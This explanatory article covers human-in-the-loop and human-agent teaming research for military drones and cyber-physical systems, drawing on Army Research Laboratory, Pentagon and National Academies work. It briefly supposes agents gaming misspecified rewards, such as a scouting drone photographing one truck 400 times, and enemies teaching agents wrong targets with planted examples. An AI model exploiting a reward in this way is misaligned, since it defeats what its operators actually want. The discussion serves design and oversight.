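# Human-in-the-loop AI for military and cyber-physical systems, and the case for human-agent teaming

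## What human-in-the-loop means for a machine that learns

Human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence is AI that relies on a person while it works, while it learns, or both. It is especially important to armed forces because their drones, ground robots and targeting software already choose some of their own actions, and a bad choice can kill someone. Much of the research comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, which has worked since the late 2010s on machines that learn from soldiers and work with them as teammates.

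"Human-in-the-loop" covers two jobs that have little to do with each other. One is authorising, where a person decides whether the machine may act. The other is teaching, where a person's demonstrations, corrections or judgments change how the machine later behaves. Debates about weapons mostly concern authorising and machine-learning papers mostly concern teaching, so two people can agree that humans belong in the loop and mean different things.

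### A drone that lands on a vehicle

A small experiment illustrates the difference. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) set out to teach an agent to land a simulated quadcopter on a platform on top of a ground vehicle. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, in software or through a machine such as a drone. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. About ten times a second, this agent took in fifteen numbers, including the drone's speed and the landing pad's position in the image from a downward-facing camera, and put out four joystick commands for roll, pitch, yaw and throttle. A landing counted as a success if the drone came down within half a metre of the platform's centre.

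An agent can learn a good policy through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward), and shifts its policy towards the actions that scored well. Goecks and colleagues trained a comparison agent this way, with no human teaching and a reward that depended only on whether the drone had landed. In an easy version of the task, where the drone sank at a fixed speed and the agent only had to tilt it, the agent landed successfully in every test after about 500 practice flights. When it also had to control the throttle, it landed less than 5% of the time after 1,000 flights, and with all four controls it failed completely.

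The other way is for people to supply what they know. Four participants taught an agent to use all four controls of a simulated drone, first by flying it themselves and then by correcting the agent as it flew. After 20 flights, the agent landed in about 90% of test runs. This illustrates the approach, but four people and a simulator are weak evidence for any general claim.

Suppose an army fielded the trial-and-error agent, on the easy version of the task, with a rule that the drone must hover until a soldier in the vehicle presses a button. The soldier would authorise every landing, but pressing the button would never change the agent's policy. By contrast, the participants shaped the behaviour of the agent they taught, though in the test runs it landed without anyone's authorisation. Engineers could combine authorisation with teaching by recording which landings the soldier refuses and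 training the agent on that record, but they would have to build this in addition to the button.

The soldier is an operator, the person who works with the agent in the field. The participants were trainers, people whose demonstrations, interventions or judgements an agent learns from. An operator can also be a trainer, and much of the Army laboratory's interest is in soldiers who are both.

### Who may approve an action

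Military writers use the loop to describe authority over force. An opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, sets out the usual three grades. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select a target and fire only when a person has authorised it. With a human on the loop, the weapon needs no authorisation, but a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, watches or intervenes. The same grades can describe actions that don't involve force.

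Ukraine already uses systems with different degrees of human control. Its Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people then validate the targets. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with having a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" with having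 a human on the loop.

The match is rough partly because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon need not approve each shot. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, with one decision. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition leaves open whether the swarm may hunt them down one at a time, so "a human authorised this" can imply much less human control than it seems to.

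A machine's authority to act is also separate from its ability. The US defence company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and markets it as having an operator on the loop. But the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The people who deploy the drone have therefore chosen to keep the operator in the loop. The official categories may also change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

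A weapon under human control can get its policy in different ways. A drone that fires only on a person's command may run on rules that an engineer wrote, behavior copied from pilots, or a policy learned from a million simulated flights.

### Who has the controls during the lesson

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) proposes moving an agent through several kinds of teaching in turn, and sorts them by who has control during the teaching.

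In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task while the computer records what she observes and does. Training then adjusts the policy until its commands come close to hers in the same situations. An agent learns steady behaviour quickly this way, but the trainer must be able to do the task, and the recording covers only the situations she encountered. A good pilot seldom drifts far from the landing pad, so an agent that copies her gets few examples of how to recover from drifting.

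In an intervention, the agent flies while a person watches and takes over for part of the task when she dislikes what it is doing. Participants in the landing experiment took over by holding down a trigger on the joystick. While they held it, the drone followed their commands, and the computer added those commands to the training data and updated the policy immediately. When they let go, the agent resumed control. Interventions therefore supply training data from difficult situations that demonstrations leave out. The results fit this explanation. Twenty flights of demonstration alone produced an agent that landed 76% of the time, while ten flights of demonstration followed by ten with interventions produced one that landed 90% of the time. Interventions alone did worst, because an agent that starts from random behaviour gives a trainer little worth correcting.

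The participant does both jobs here with one trigger, which is probably why people confuse them. The trigger lets her override the agent, which makes her a human on the loop, and each squeeze also teaches the agent. But the two jobs are separable. If the computer discards the correction, she can still override the agent but teaches it nothing. The override also does not have to be human. Runtime assurance uses a separate, checked component to override a learned policy when it nears a safety limit. Goecks and colleagues argue for a person instead, because people can foresee outcomes and read a changing situation, whereas automatic limits might stop an agent from exploring enough to become capable. They note that this moves the fail-safe from the developer to the user, which they consider an advantage, though a safety engineer might disagree. They also concede that their method needs someone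 to watch the agent at all times.

With evaluative feedback, the agent stays in control throughout while a person scores its behaviour as it happens, often only as "good" or "bad". The person does not need to be able to fly the drone, but must know what it is supposed to achieve. Waytowich and colleagues also count preferences as evaluative feedback. To give preferences, the trainer watches short clips of the agent's behaviour and ranks them from best to worst.

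Because scoring every attempt by hand is exhausting, researchers often train a reward model, a learned estimate of how a person would score the agent's behaviour, and use it to train the agent by reinforcement learning. They can build the model from scores, rankings or demonstrations. With demonstrations, they have to infer what a person wanted from what she did, which is unreliable, as Waytowich and colleagues point out, because many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. Whatever the source, the agent learns to score well on the model, so where the model is wrong about what the person wants, practice makes the agent better at the wrong behaviour.

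As control passes from the trainer to the agent, the trainer has less work to do, but the agent has more chances to crash.

### Physical equipment, and teams

A cyber-physical system consists of computers that sense and control physical equipment. In a military drone, sensors measure motion and a computer controls the motors. In a civilian power grid, software reads the state of lines and substations and operates switches. Unlike a bad command in a word processor, a command that crashes a drone or cuts power to a hospital can't be undone.

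The term *cyber-physical* leaves out people, and some engineers think that is a mistake. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) treats the human, the equipment and the computers as a single system, and describes the human as usually the hardest part to predict. This is awkward for a learning agent, because the human is also its teacher.

Human-agent teaming goes further than authorising or teaching, because people and agents pursue a shared goal and adjust to each other. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) review many related terms in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with two co-authors from the Army laboratory. The closest to the sense used here is "human-autonomy teaming", in which humans and autonomous agents have distinct roles, depend on each other and work towards the same ends. They hold that machines must act as teammates "rather than mere tools". By that standard,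 the landing drone and its trainer are at best a partial team. The agent adjusts to the person, but once the drone lands properly the person has little left to do.

DeCostanza, Marathe and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Human-Agent Teaming*, expect future military teams to include networked agents that anticipate what the team needs and make decisions both on their own and with their human teammates. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has a ten-year research programme on human-agent teaming, called STRONG, which runs to fiscal year 2029.

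### Three meanings of "seamless"

Advocates of teaming like the word "seamless". Chen and colleagues use it in the first sentence of their introduction without defining it. The word can mean at least three things, which do not all have the same implications.

"Seamless" can mean that control passes between person and agent quickly and without mishap. The joystick trigger is seamless in this sense, and an engineer can test the claim by timing the handovers and counting the crashes.

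Human-in-the-loop can also mean continuous mutual adjustment. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes this approach, with autonomy that people can adjust, two-way feedback and shared decisions, but acknowledges that no cohesive framework yet combines them. Mutual adjustment is harder to achieve than handover and much harder to measure. The same paper cites an experiment with a simulated or physical search-and-rescue task for humans and robots, in which structured co-learning could improve people's understanding of their partner without necessarily improving the team's results.

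Finally, it can mean a boundary that the operator no longer notices, so that she stops registering which actions are hers and which are the agent's. This would appeal to a soldier with too much to attend to. For weapons, however, the Department of Defense asks for nearly the opposite, an interface that operators can readily understand, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. (The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so a drone that only lands on vehicles is exempt.) Because operators can't easily reject an output they haven't noticed, a visible boundary helps to guard against over-reliance, or automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to its rejection. Easy handover also needs a visible boundary, since a pilot who is unsure whether she has the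 controls can't easily hand them over.

### What the disagreement is about

There are three views about what to build. Waytowich and colleagues at the Army laboratory want agents that soldiers can train "on-the-fly", without expert programming, and then work with as a team. Others want a supervised tool whose behaviour does not change after testing. The Pentagon requires new testing after changes to a fielded weapon, which favours this second view but does not forbid learning. Still others want machines that can act without an operator. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants drone operators off the battlefield, and The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective. The choice among them depends on whether operators can teach fast enough, whether their preferences are the right target, how their feedback fails, and whether human-agent teams do better.

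## What battlefields and cyber-physical systems demand of a learning agent

Whether a machine is a teachable teammate, a fixed tool or acts alone, it would have to work with expensive equipment, unreliable radio links and someone trying to destroy it. Much of ordinary machine learning assumes that a program can fail thousands of times without consequence and that nobody is trying to fool it.

Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, most of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory, give the fullest account of these conditions in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024). Command and control means making decisions, giving orders and tracking the results. The researchers are arguing for the kind of research they do, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but they are candid about what current methods can't do. A civilian power grid is a useful comparison because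 it involves the same demands from physical equipment but few of those from war.

### Learning without wrecking the equipment

The trial-and-error drone made its hundreds of practice flights in a simulator, where crashes did no damage. An army that ran the same training outdoors would lose drones and might hurt people. On a power grid, an agent learning this way would open circuit breakers to find out what happens. Free exploration on live equipment is therefore too dangerous, and the agent has to learn from a simulator, from records or from people.

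A simulator is useful only to the extent that it resembles the system it models. In the National Academies' *2022 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024), named in part for the laboratory's parent command, DEVCOM, a panel of outside scientists admired the laboratory's simulations of military vehicles rolling over on rough ground, but nobody appeared to have validated them. The panel suggested driving real vehicles over the same type of terrain before simulating anything harder. In the *2023 Assessment* (2024), a second panel warned that systems trained on synthetic data could fail badly in the real world, and that very few researchers had studied how such data differ from real data.

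The data a learning agent needs are scarce and sometimes wrong. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), who surveyed reinforcement learning for the Army laboratory, list three ways that data fall short: the situation is new, the data set is too small to support accurate predictions, or something such as sensor noise or an enemy has corrupted it. Civilian data and software don't always suit military use. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026), a laboratory scientist points out that commercial self-driving software often assumes there are roads. A grid company is better off because it has years of measurements from ordinary days, but it has few recordings of major failures, when its staff would most want help.

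The laboratory uses the term "Soldier-guided adaptation" for methods that let soldiers train and adapt machines in the field. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, a slide presentation by Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), sets five requirements for these methods: they must need less data, need less hand-labelling, retrain much faster, work without experts, and apply to different kinds of autonomy, from driving to finding targets. The last requirement matters because soldiers would soon stop teaching machines if each one had to be taught in a different way.

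The 2022 panel praised the laboratory's outside partners for cutting a training set from a billion data points to 100 million. If each data point were one observation, collected ten times a second as on the landing drone, 100 million would still take about 116 days of continuous flying. A soldier can't supply that much data in an afternoon, so the agent must have most of its ability before she starts teaching, and her teaching can only adjust it.

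The requirement to "work without experts" excludes any method in which an engineer must rewrite the reward whenever the agent misbehaves. Trainers must be able to teach by doing things they already know how to do. One laboratory demonstration used a soldier's handling of a gun to collect examples of targets and non-targets, then trained recognition software on them. The National Academies panel found the demonstration interesting but thought users should first learn some basics of machine learning, which somewhat weakens the requirement. The panel also worried that supplying examples could be a poor use of soldiers' time, and that as machines take over more of the work, people may lose the expertise they need to teach the machines. An army that relies on soldiers as trainers would then have to keep them practising jobs its machines normally do.

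### Opponents and changing aims

An enemy changes its behavior to defeat a learning agent. Grid companies also have to worry about hackers, but the electricity they manage doesn't adapt in this way. Lane and Rexwinkle expect hostile activity to force regular changes in what autonomous systems can do. They describe combat decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and say that attacks will break it. At best, an attack only stops the decisions, but at worst they continue under the enemy's control.

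Suppose an enemy parks decoys with square roofs, and soldiers correct their drone until it ignores square roofs. Without those corrections, the drone would have kept chasing the decoys, but now it will miss real vehicles if the enemy puts square roofs on them. The agent needs to change, but someone also needs to check what it has learned. Madison and colleagues concede that existing methods for predicting other agents don't work robustly when each side sees only part of the situation, and can't reliably detect when another agent has changed its behaviour.

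One's own side changes too, as commanders revise the mission, vehicles break down, and units join or leave. In most simulations the team and its abilities stay fixed, so an agent trained there gets no practice at losing a teammate. Asher and colleagues warn that an agent that is "simply acting optimal" may cause catastrophic losses if the mission has changed unexpectedly. "Optimal" here means optimal for the reward specified beforehand. If a drone has learned to reach a river crossing as fast as possible, and its unit now wants to watch the crossing unnoticed, rushing there could give the unit away. An operator must be able to give the agent a new aim without retraining it from scratch.

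### Broken links and small computers

Military planners describe their communications as denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. An enemy may jam radio signals, as both sides do in Ukraine, or a hill may block them. An agent that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure will sometimes get no answer, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when that happens.

Most research has dealt with communication problems milder than jamming. According to Madison and colleagues, studies of planning with poor communications typically let agents share only certain predictions, let them communicate only when they are close together, or delay their messages. In 2023, the National Academies panel saw one simple remedy, developed in a student's summer project that extended earlier laboratory work. A robot that had to leave radio range to gather data recorded the signal strength on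 its way out, then retraced its path until it could transmit. This works if the robot can safely return the same way, which is doubtful under fire. The panel also wanted a vehicle that had been out of contact to explain why it went silent and how it reconnected. The operator of a learning agent would also want to know whether it had learned anything while out of contact.

Without a link, the agent can't use a distant data centre, so its computer must fit on the vehicle and run on its power. Madison and colleagues expect soldiers in the field to have the computing that future AI needs "potentially as early as 2040". The Army laboratory already demonstrated target detection and tracking without an internet connection in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. But running a trained model takes much less computing than training one,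 so a vehicle that can detect targets on its own may not be able to retrain its model.

Fewer people are also available to teach the agent. An Abrams tank has a crew of four, whereas Lane and Rexwinkle give a ratio of less than one soldier per system for the vehicles the Army plans next. These crews could not give an agent the full attention that a participant gave the landing drone.

### Direction from several people

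A military agent rarely answers to one person. A brigade commander sets the aim, a company commander decides how to pursue it, and a sergeant tells the robot to get out of the ditch. Most methods for learning from people, by contrast, either learn from a single person or treat several people as if they were one, as Madison and colleagues report. Methods that break a task into levels typically stop at two, and those that accept human feedback accept it at only one. This leaves no good way for the agent to work out that the sergeant is correcting its driving and not countermanding the brigade. (What to do when people's feedback conflicts is a separate problem.)

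Staff also rotate. If the agent has adapted to one operator, her replacement inherits behavior that he didn't teach it and may not know about. But if everything it learned from her is erased when she leaves, her work is wasted. The number of available staff can also drop suddenly. Madison and colleagues describe a case where only two people remain available and some expertise is missing altogether. A grid control room also has shift changes and a chain of authority, but its staff can usually telephone each other.

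The time for giving direction varies from minutes to days, and Army doctrine tells commanders to use a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates. With six hours before an operation, a brigade gets two hours to plan. If the battalion below follows the same rule, it gets 80 minutes, and the company below that gets about 53. A planning agent that takes five hours to produce an excellent brigade plan has therefore failed. The agent should produce a rough plan quickly and improve it if there is time.

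### What physical control adds

The landing drone's agent sent a command every tenth of a second. In that time, the computer had to read the sensors, work out a response and send it to the motors. If the computer took longer, the drone kept moving anyway. People usually need more than a tenth of a second just to react, so a person could approve the decision to land but not each command.

A power grid also has a fast cycle and a slow one. When a power line short-circuits, an automatic relay typically has to detect the fault and trip a breaker within about a tenth of a second, before the current damages equipment or disrupts generators elsewhere. Control-room operators then have minutes to decide how to reroute power. In both cases, engineers have to keep slow computation and human approval out of the fast cycle, so "human in the loop" has to refer to a slower loop around it.

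Control has to be stable as well as fast, which means that its corrections must shrink an error over time. Suppose a drone is one metre to the right of the centre of its landing pad, and at every step the computer moves it towards the centre by the distance it last measured. With up-to-date measurements, the drone reaches the centre in one step. If every measurement is one step old, the drone still reaches the centre, but the computer then acts on the old reading and moves it another metre. The drone keeps swinging between one metre to the left and one metre to the right. If the measurements are two steps old, the swings grow, to two metres on the left and then four on the right.

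The general rule for this toy drone is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

where x is the distance from the pad, k is the fraction of the measured error that the computer corrects at each step, and d is the delay in steps. The swings die away only if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one step, and below about 0.62 with two. Real drones have momentum, which the formula leaves out and which often makes delay more troublesome.

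A learned policy that flew perfectly in a simulator with instant sensors may therefore be unstable on a real drone whose camera lags by a fifth of a second. A soldier who teaches a sluggish drone to respond more sharply is in effect raising k, so the policy can become unstable even if each correction is sensible.

One way around this is to have the agent learn less. In a project that the National Academies panel reviewed in 2023, people's demonstrations, interventions and feedback changed only the settings of an existing navigation program. The panel much preferred this to learning navigation from scratch. It criticized the project for running the robots in tidy indoor spaces on simplified missions, and for reporting how long the robots took even though the goal was robust navigation. It suggested showing that the robots could recover from noisy sensors and failed hardware.

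Finally, some actions can't be undone. A drone can abandon an approach and try again, but nobody can recall a shot, and one wrongly opened breaker can overload other lines and black out a region. Feedback given after such an action can only improve later ones, so designers can require approval beforehand or add an automatic override (runtime assurance). But waiting for approval isn't always safe, because the delay can let a short circuit keep burning before a relay cuts it off, or let an incoming drone get past an interceptor.

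### What the Army's research has produced

The National Academies panel of 2022 called the laboratory's human-guided adaptation team a leader in the field, partly because it had won a competition to train agents in the video game Minecraft, where goals are subjective and a program has a huge number of possible actions. The panel's main complaint was that projects moved to real equipment too late, so errors might be compounding unnoticed. In another project, one person and an AI played ten games of Tetris at once, as a stand-in for one soldier directing many machines. The panel asked whether the laboratory planned to repeat this with Army hardware, and where lag and data outages would cause trouble. These criticisms concern work from several years ago. The National Academies held a planning meeting for a newer review in February 2025 and list it as still in progress.

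More recent news comes mostly from the Army itself. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes tools for planning, carrying out and reviewing missions, which let soldiers find out when and why a robot deviated and then correct it. The programme's manager says the programme also keeps refining the Army's software to counter enemies' adaptations. This is the right goal, but the announcement includes no figures for how long a correction takes or how often it works.

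In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT, which uses generative AI to propose military plans, to a large exercise in California. It is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Its programme manager, quoted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), said that communicating intent to machines across a scattered team was a major hurdle. COA-GPT partly addresses this by letting leaders at several levels draw on a shared map. So taking direction from several people was still a research problem two years after Madison and colleagues described the need for it.

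The best evidence of teams at work is a laboratory study from September 2026, reported in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). In two weeks of simulation, 13 soldiers ran a formation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones against a human-controlled opposing force. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions grew more complex. These results are encouraging for how a small group of soldiers coordinates with machines in a simulator, but they provide little evidence about whether the soldiers could teach those machines.

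In October 2026 the Army's acting secretary ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal year 2028 include autonomous weapons, combat vehicles and reconnaissance. Madison and colleagues expected small applications of interactive learning by about 2029 and advanced ones by 2040, allowing for military testing and security rules. If both schedules hold, the Army will have large numbers of autonomous machines for a decade or so before soldiers can do much to teach them.

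### Where the demands conflict

Quick adaptation conflicts with prior testing. If the enemy changes tactics on Monday and soldiers retrain their drones that night, the drones will fly on Tuesday with a policy that no test team has seen. This is dangerous because a small change can make a stable machine unstable, as the toy drone shows. Madison and colleagues leave open whether policies should be learned in advance or during operations. Lane and Rexwinkle's plans suggest a compromise in which drones are retrained between missions. Engineers could use the same pause to run the new policy through a standard set of simulated situations, but this catches only the failures that somebody thought to include. A grid company can usually wait for a longer set of tests, while on a battlefield the wait gives the enemy more time to exploit the old policy.

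Learning from little data conflicts with resisting deception. If an agent can learn a new target from five examples, five bad examples can teach it a wrong one, whether they come from a tired soldier or from the enemy. Requiring more examples makes the agent harder to fool but slower to teach.

Broken communication links disrupt close human guidance, since interventions require a person to watch the agent throughout. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on a method that partly replaces the person. While present, the person scores the agent's behaviour on a continuous scale, and the computer uses the scores for training and stores them. After the person leaves, a reward model trained on the stored scores provides the feedback so that the agent can keep learning.

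On a battlefield, this would let training continue while the link is jammed, if the vehicle had enough computing power. But the model reflects her judgement only up to when the link broke. If the enemy or the mission has changed since then, the agent will keep getting better at what she used to want. Stopping all learning whenever the link drops avoids this, but it also means the agent can't adapt while it is cut off. For weapons, at least, that tradeoff seems worthwhile, because nobody is there to notice what the agent has learned.

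| Demand | Cause | Consequence for design |
|---|---|---|
| No free exploration on live equipment | Failed trials destroy equipment or hurt people | Train with people, records and simulators that engineers have checked against real vehicles |
| Little data and quick retraining | Places and tactics are new, and soldiers have little time | Build most of the ability beforehand and let soldiers adjust it |
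| Teaching without programming | The trainers are soldiers | Accept demonstrations, corrections and judgements |
| Working through broken links | Jamming, distance and terrain | Decide in advance what the agent may do, and whether it may learn, when alone |
| Resistance to deception | Opponents adapt and plant false evidence | Check new lessons before the agent acts on them |
| New aims during a mission | Commanders revise plans and units suffer losses | Let operators change the aim without retraining from scratch |
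| Direction from several levels, through staff changes | Chains of command and rotation | Record who taught or ordered what, and with what authority |
| Computing on the vehicle | No dependable link to a data centre, and limited power | Use small models and do heavy training between missions |
| A fixed deadline for each control step | Equipment keeps moving while the computer works | Keep human approval and slow computation outside the fast cycle |
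| Stability | Delay can turn corrections into growing swings | Limit what the agent can change, and retest with real delays after each update |
| Care with actions that nobody can undo | Shots, crashes and blackouts are final | Require approval or a separate check beforehand, with a safe default if no answer comes |

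## The case for agents that learn alongside their operators

The Army laboratory's answer to these demands is an agent that keeps learning from the soldiers who use it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write a complete reward for a military task in advance.
2. Conditions and aims change after the army takes delivery of the agent.
3. Operators know the task but can't program.
4. People and machines are good at different things.
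5. So the agent should learn from its operators, and each should adjust to the other.

The premises are all plausible, though some need qualifying. The conclusion takes more work than its supporters tend to assume.

### Why not just program it?

The reward for a scouting drone has to spell out things a human scout would understand without being told. For example, an engineer might give a drone one point for every photograph of an enemy vehicle at a river crossing, and it could photograph the same parked truck 400 times. If he changes the rule to count each vehicle once, the drone might fly low enough to get shot at. If he then deducts points for getting shot at, it might learn not to leave its base.

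Waytowich and colleagues make the milder claim that standard reinforcement learning tends to fail in physical settings where a reward is missing or too hard to design by hand. Even a correct reward can be of little use, as when the landing drone failed to learn all four controls by trial and error.

Even a perfect reward would go out of date when the enemy or the mission changed, and the operator is often the first to notice. She may not be able to write code, or even put what she knows into words, but she can show it. Waytowich and colleagues cite a self-driving car that learned to steer from about a hundred hours of people driving, and none of those drivers had to explain how to take a corner. (A hundred hours is also a lot of driving, if the attack is tomorrow.)

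The claim that people and machines have different strengths comes mostly from writers on teamwork. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, credit people with adaptability, intuition and creativity, and machines with computing power and precision. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, say something similar about cars, where the computer reacts faster and stays vigilant while the driver has better judgement and copes better with novelty. They also point to chess, where average players with computers sometimes beat grandmasters, but chess programs are now so strong that it is doubtful what a human partner adds. Anyone who claims complementary strengths therefore has to show them for each task, and check again when the machine improves. Knowing what the commander actually wants is a good candidate for a lasting human strength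 on the battlefield.

### The Cycle-of-Learning

Waytowich and colleagues modelled their framework, the Cycle-of-Learning, on how one person teaches another. A teacher demonstrates the task, steps in while the student practises, and offers criticism once the student is fairly good. The agent goes through the same three stages and then practises alone.

The computer uses the recordings from the demonstration stage to train a policy that imitates the trainer and to infer a reward model from her actions.

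The agent then performs the task with that policy, and she takes over when it is about to do something bad. Each intervention adds to the recordings, and the computer updates both the policy and the reward model. It also calculates a score from how much she intervened and uses it to start training a critic, which estimates how well things will go after the agent takes a particular action. This helps because consequences are delayed. If a drone tilts too far and crashes three seconds later, the critic lets the computer penalize the tilt as well as the crash.

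In the evaluation stage, the operator scores the agent's actions without taking control. These scores update the critic, the policy and the reward model. Finally, the agent practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the scores instead of the operator. The cycle starts again with each new task.

Waytowich and colleagues describe the human as a valuable but finite source of information, so the design sensibly uses most of her effort early, when the agent performs worst.

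Somebody still has to decide when to move from one stage to the next, and they propose three criteria. One is performance: move on when the agent reaches a set standard, such as eight good landings out of ten, or when the trainer sees that it has stopped improving. Another is supply: if the pilots can spare only an hour for demonstrations, move on after an hour. The last compares the agent's choices with the person's, using a quantity called the advantage:

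A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the computer's estimate of the total future score if the agent takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is its estimate for that situation in general. If a drone is drifting in a situation worth 5, and the soldier's correction is worth 7, the correction has an advantage of 2. Once the agent's own actions have a larger advantage than the soldier's, it has less to gain from her corrections.

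This test can fail when the reward model is wrong. When both actions respond to the same situation, V(s) is the same for both, so the test only compares their Q values. The computer calculates Q from the reward model, which it learned from the same soldier. If that model overrates steep descents, the agent's steep descents will score higher than the soldier's gentle ones, and the agent will stop learning from her when it still needs her lessons.

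Waytowich and colleagues published the framework without an experiment, and they concede that the switching criteria need more investigation. The landing experiment tested demonstrations followed by interventions, so it supports only the first half of the cycle. Waytowich and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in each kind of teaching. Copying often needs a great many demonstrations. Interventions don't scale to tasks that take millions of observations to learn. If the agent acts faster than people can react, the computer may be unable to match a score to the right action.

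Each stage is meant to make up for the shortcomings of the others, but an error from a sloppy demonstration can remain in the reward model until the last stage, when nobody is there to correct it.

### What partners need from each other

In the Cycle-of-Learning, the agent does nearly all the adjusting, but a team needs more than that. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues set out four requirements for people who work together. They must agree, often tacitly, to pursue the joint goal and to signal if they are dropping out. They must be able to predict each other, and to direct each other as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

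Common ground takes effort even between humans. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he had to do an aide's job and call the man to check.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had boiled the requirements for machines down to two. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it. Johnson and Vera separate the present from the future and get three:

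- Observability: each partner can see the other's relevant status. A soldier can see that her drone is short of battery.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. She knows that the drone will turn back if the wind picks up.
- Directability: each can influence the other. She can tell the drone to wait, and it can warn her about a vehicle that she hasn't seen.

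All three are supposed to work in both directions, but machines are much worse at the direction that requires understanding people. For example, a drone that can't detect when its operator is under fire could ask her to approve a route during the attack.

Johnson and Vera's best example is a planning program that NASA fielded in 2002 for its Mars rovers. Engineers entered the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a button marked "Plan All", and the program produced an optimal plan that no human could easily check or change. The engineers called it "the blender". They asked for a way to pin activities in place and got one, but the designers who watched them work decided that pinning did not fix the underlying problem. They had the algorithm rewritten to change people's choices as little as possible. Planning became much faster than anyone had expected,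 and NASA used the program on later missions.

Their example of failure, the US Navy's littoral combat ship, is less convincing. Automation cut the crew to about a third of a frigate's, but the sailors needed 18 months of training instead of six, and the ship met about a third of a frigate's mission goals. The Navy therefore got about the same output per sailor for three times the training. Johnson and Vera blame designers who neglected the crew's role, but they admit they have no data on how much effort went into teamwork, and a warship can miss its goals for many other reasons.

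Johnson and Vera's view of the car industry hasn't held up so well. They thought it significant that Tesla, which kept the driver involved, was already selling cars, while Waymo, which treated people as passengers, was not. Waymo has since carried paying customers with nobody at the wheel. Some machines evidently need less help from a human teammate than Johnson and Vera expected, at least on mapped city streets outside combat.

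None of this was new in 2019. A letter to the magazine that published their article, *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), complained that the letter's writers and many others had been making the case for three decades.

### The National Academies' conditions

The most authoritative assessment is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a different committee from the panels that reviewed the Army laboratory. The committee favoured teaming as a goal for research and design, but noted that current AI fell "substantially short" of what an effective teammate needs.

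The committee also judged, contrary to a common assumption, that a human-AI team won't outperform either people or AI alone unless people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. It also noted that decades of research show people often struggle to oversee automation, partly because they are bad at staying alert and partly because the technology gives them too little information.

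The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected to the word "teammate" because he thought it led people to expect too much. He preferred terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves the person. The committee, which wanted humans in charge, replied that armed forces already work with dogs and other animals, and that a team's members need not be equal in ability or authority. But elsewhere in the report it conceded part of Shneiderman's point, citing research in which people wanted autonomous teammates to be at least as good as human ones.

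The National Academies committee identified a drawback that advocates of learning agents rarely mention. If an agent keeps updating its skills, the army must keep reassessing how it trains the people who work with it. The committee also wanted systems that change over time to be more transparent, and to be tested throughout their life cycle to catch software drifting from its original behaviour.

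The committee's research programme runs for up to 15 years, and the committee called these priorities prerequisites for introducing AI safely into critical situations. Part of its report is now out of date, because it listed machines' poor grasp of ordinary language as an obstacle to training teams, and language models have since removed much of that problem. But a drone that speaks fluently may still be hard to predict.

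### A model of learning in both directions

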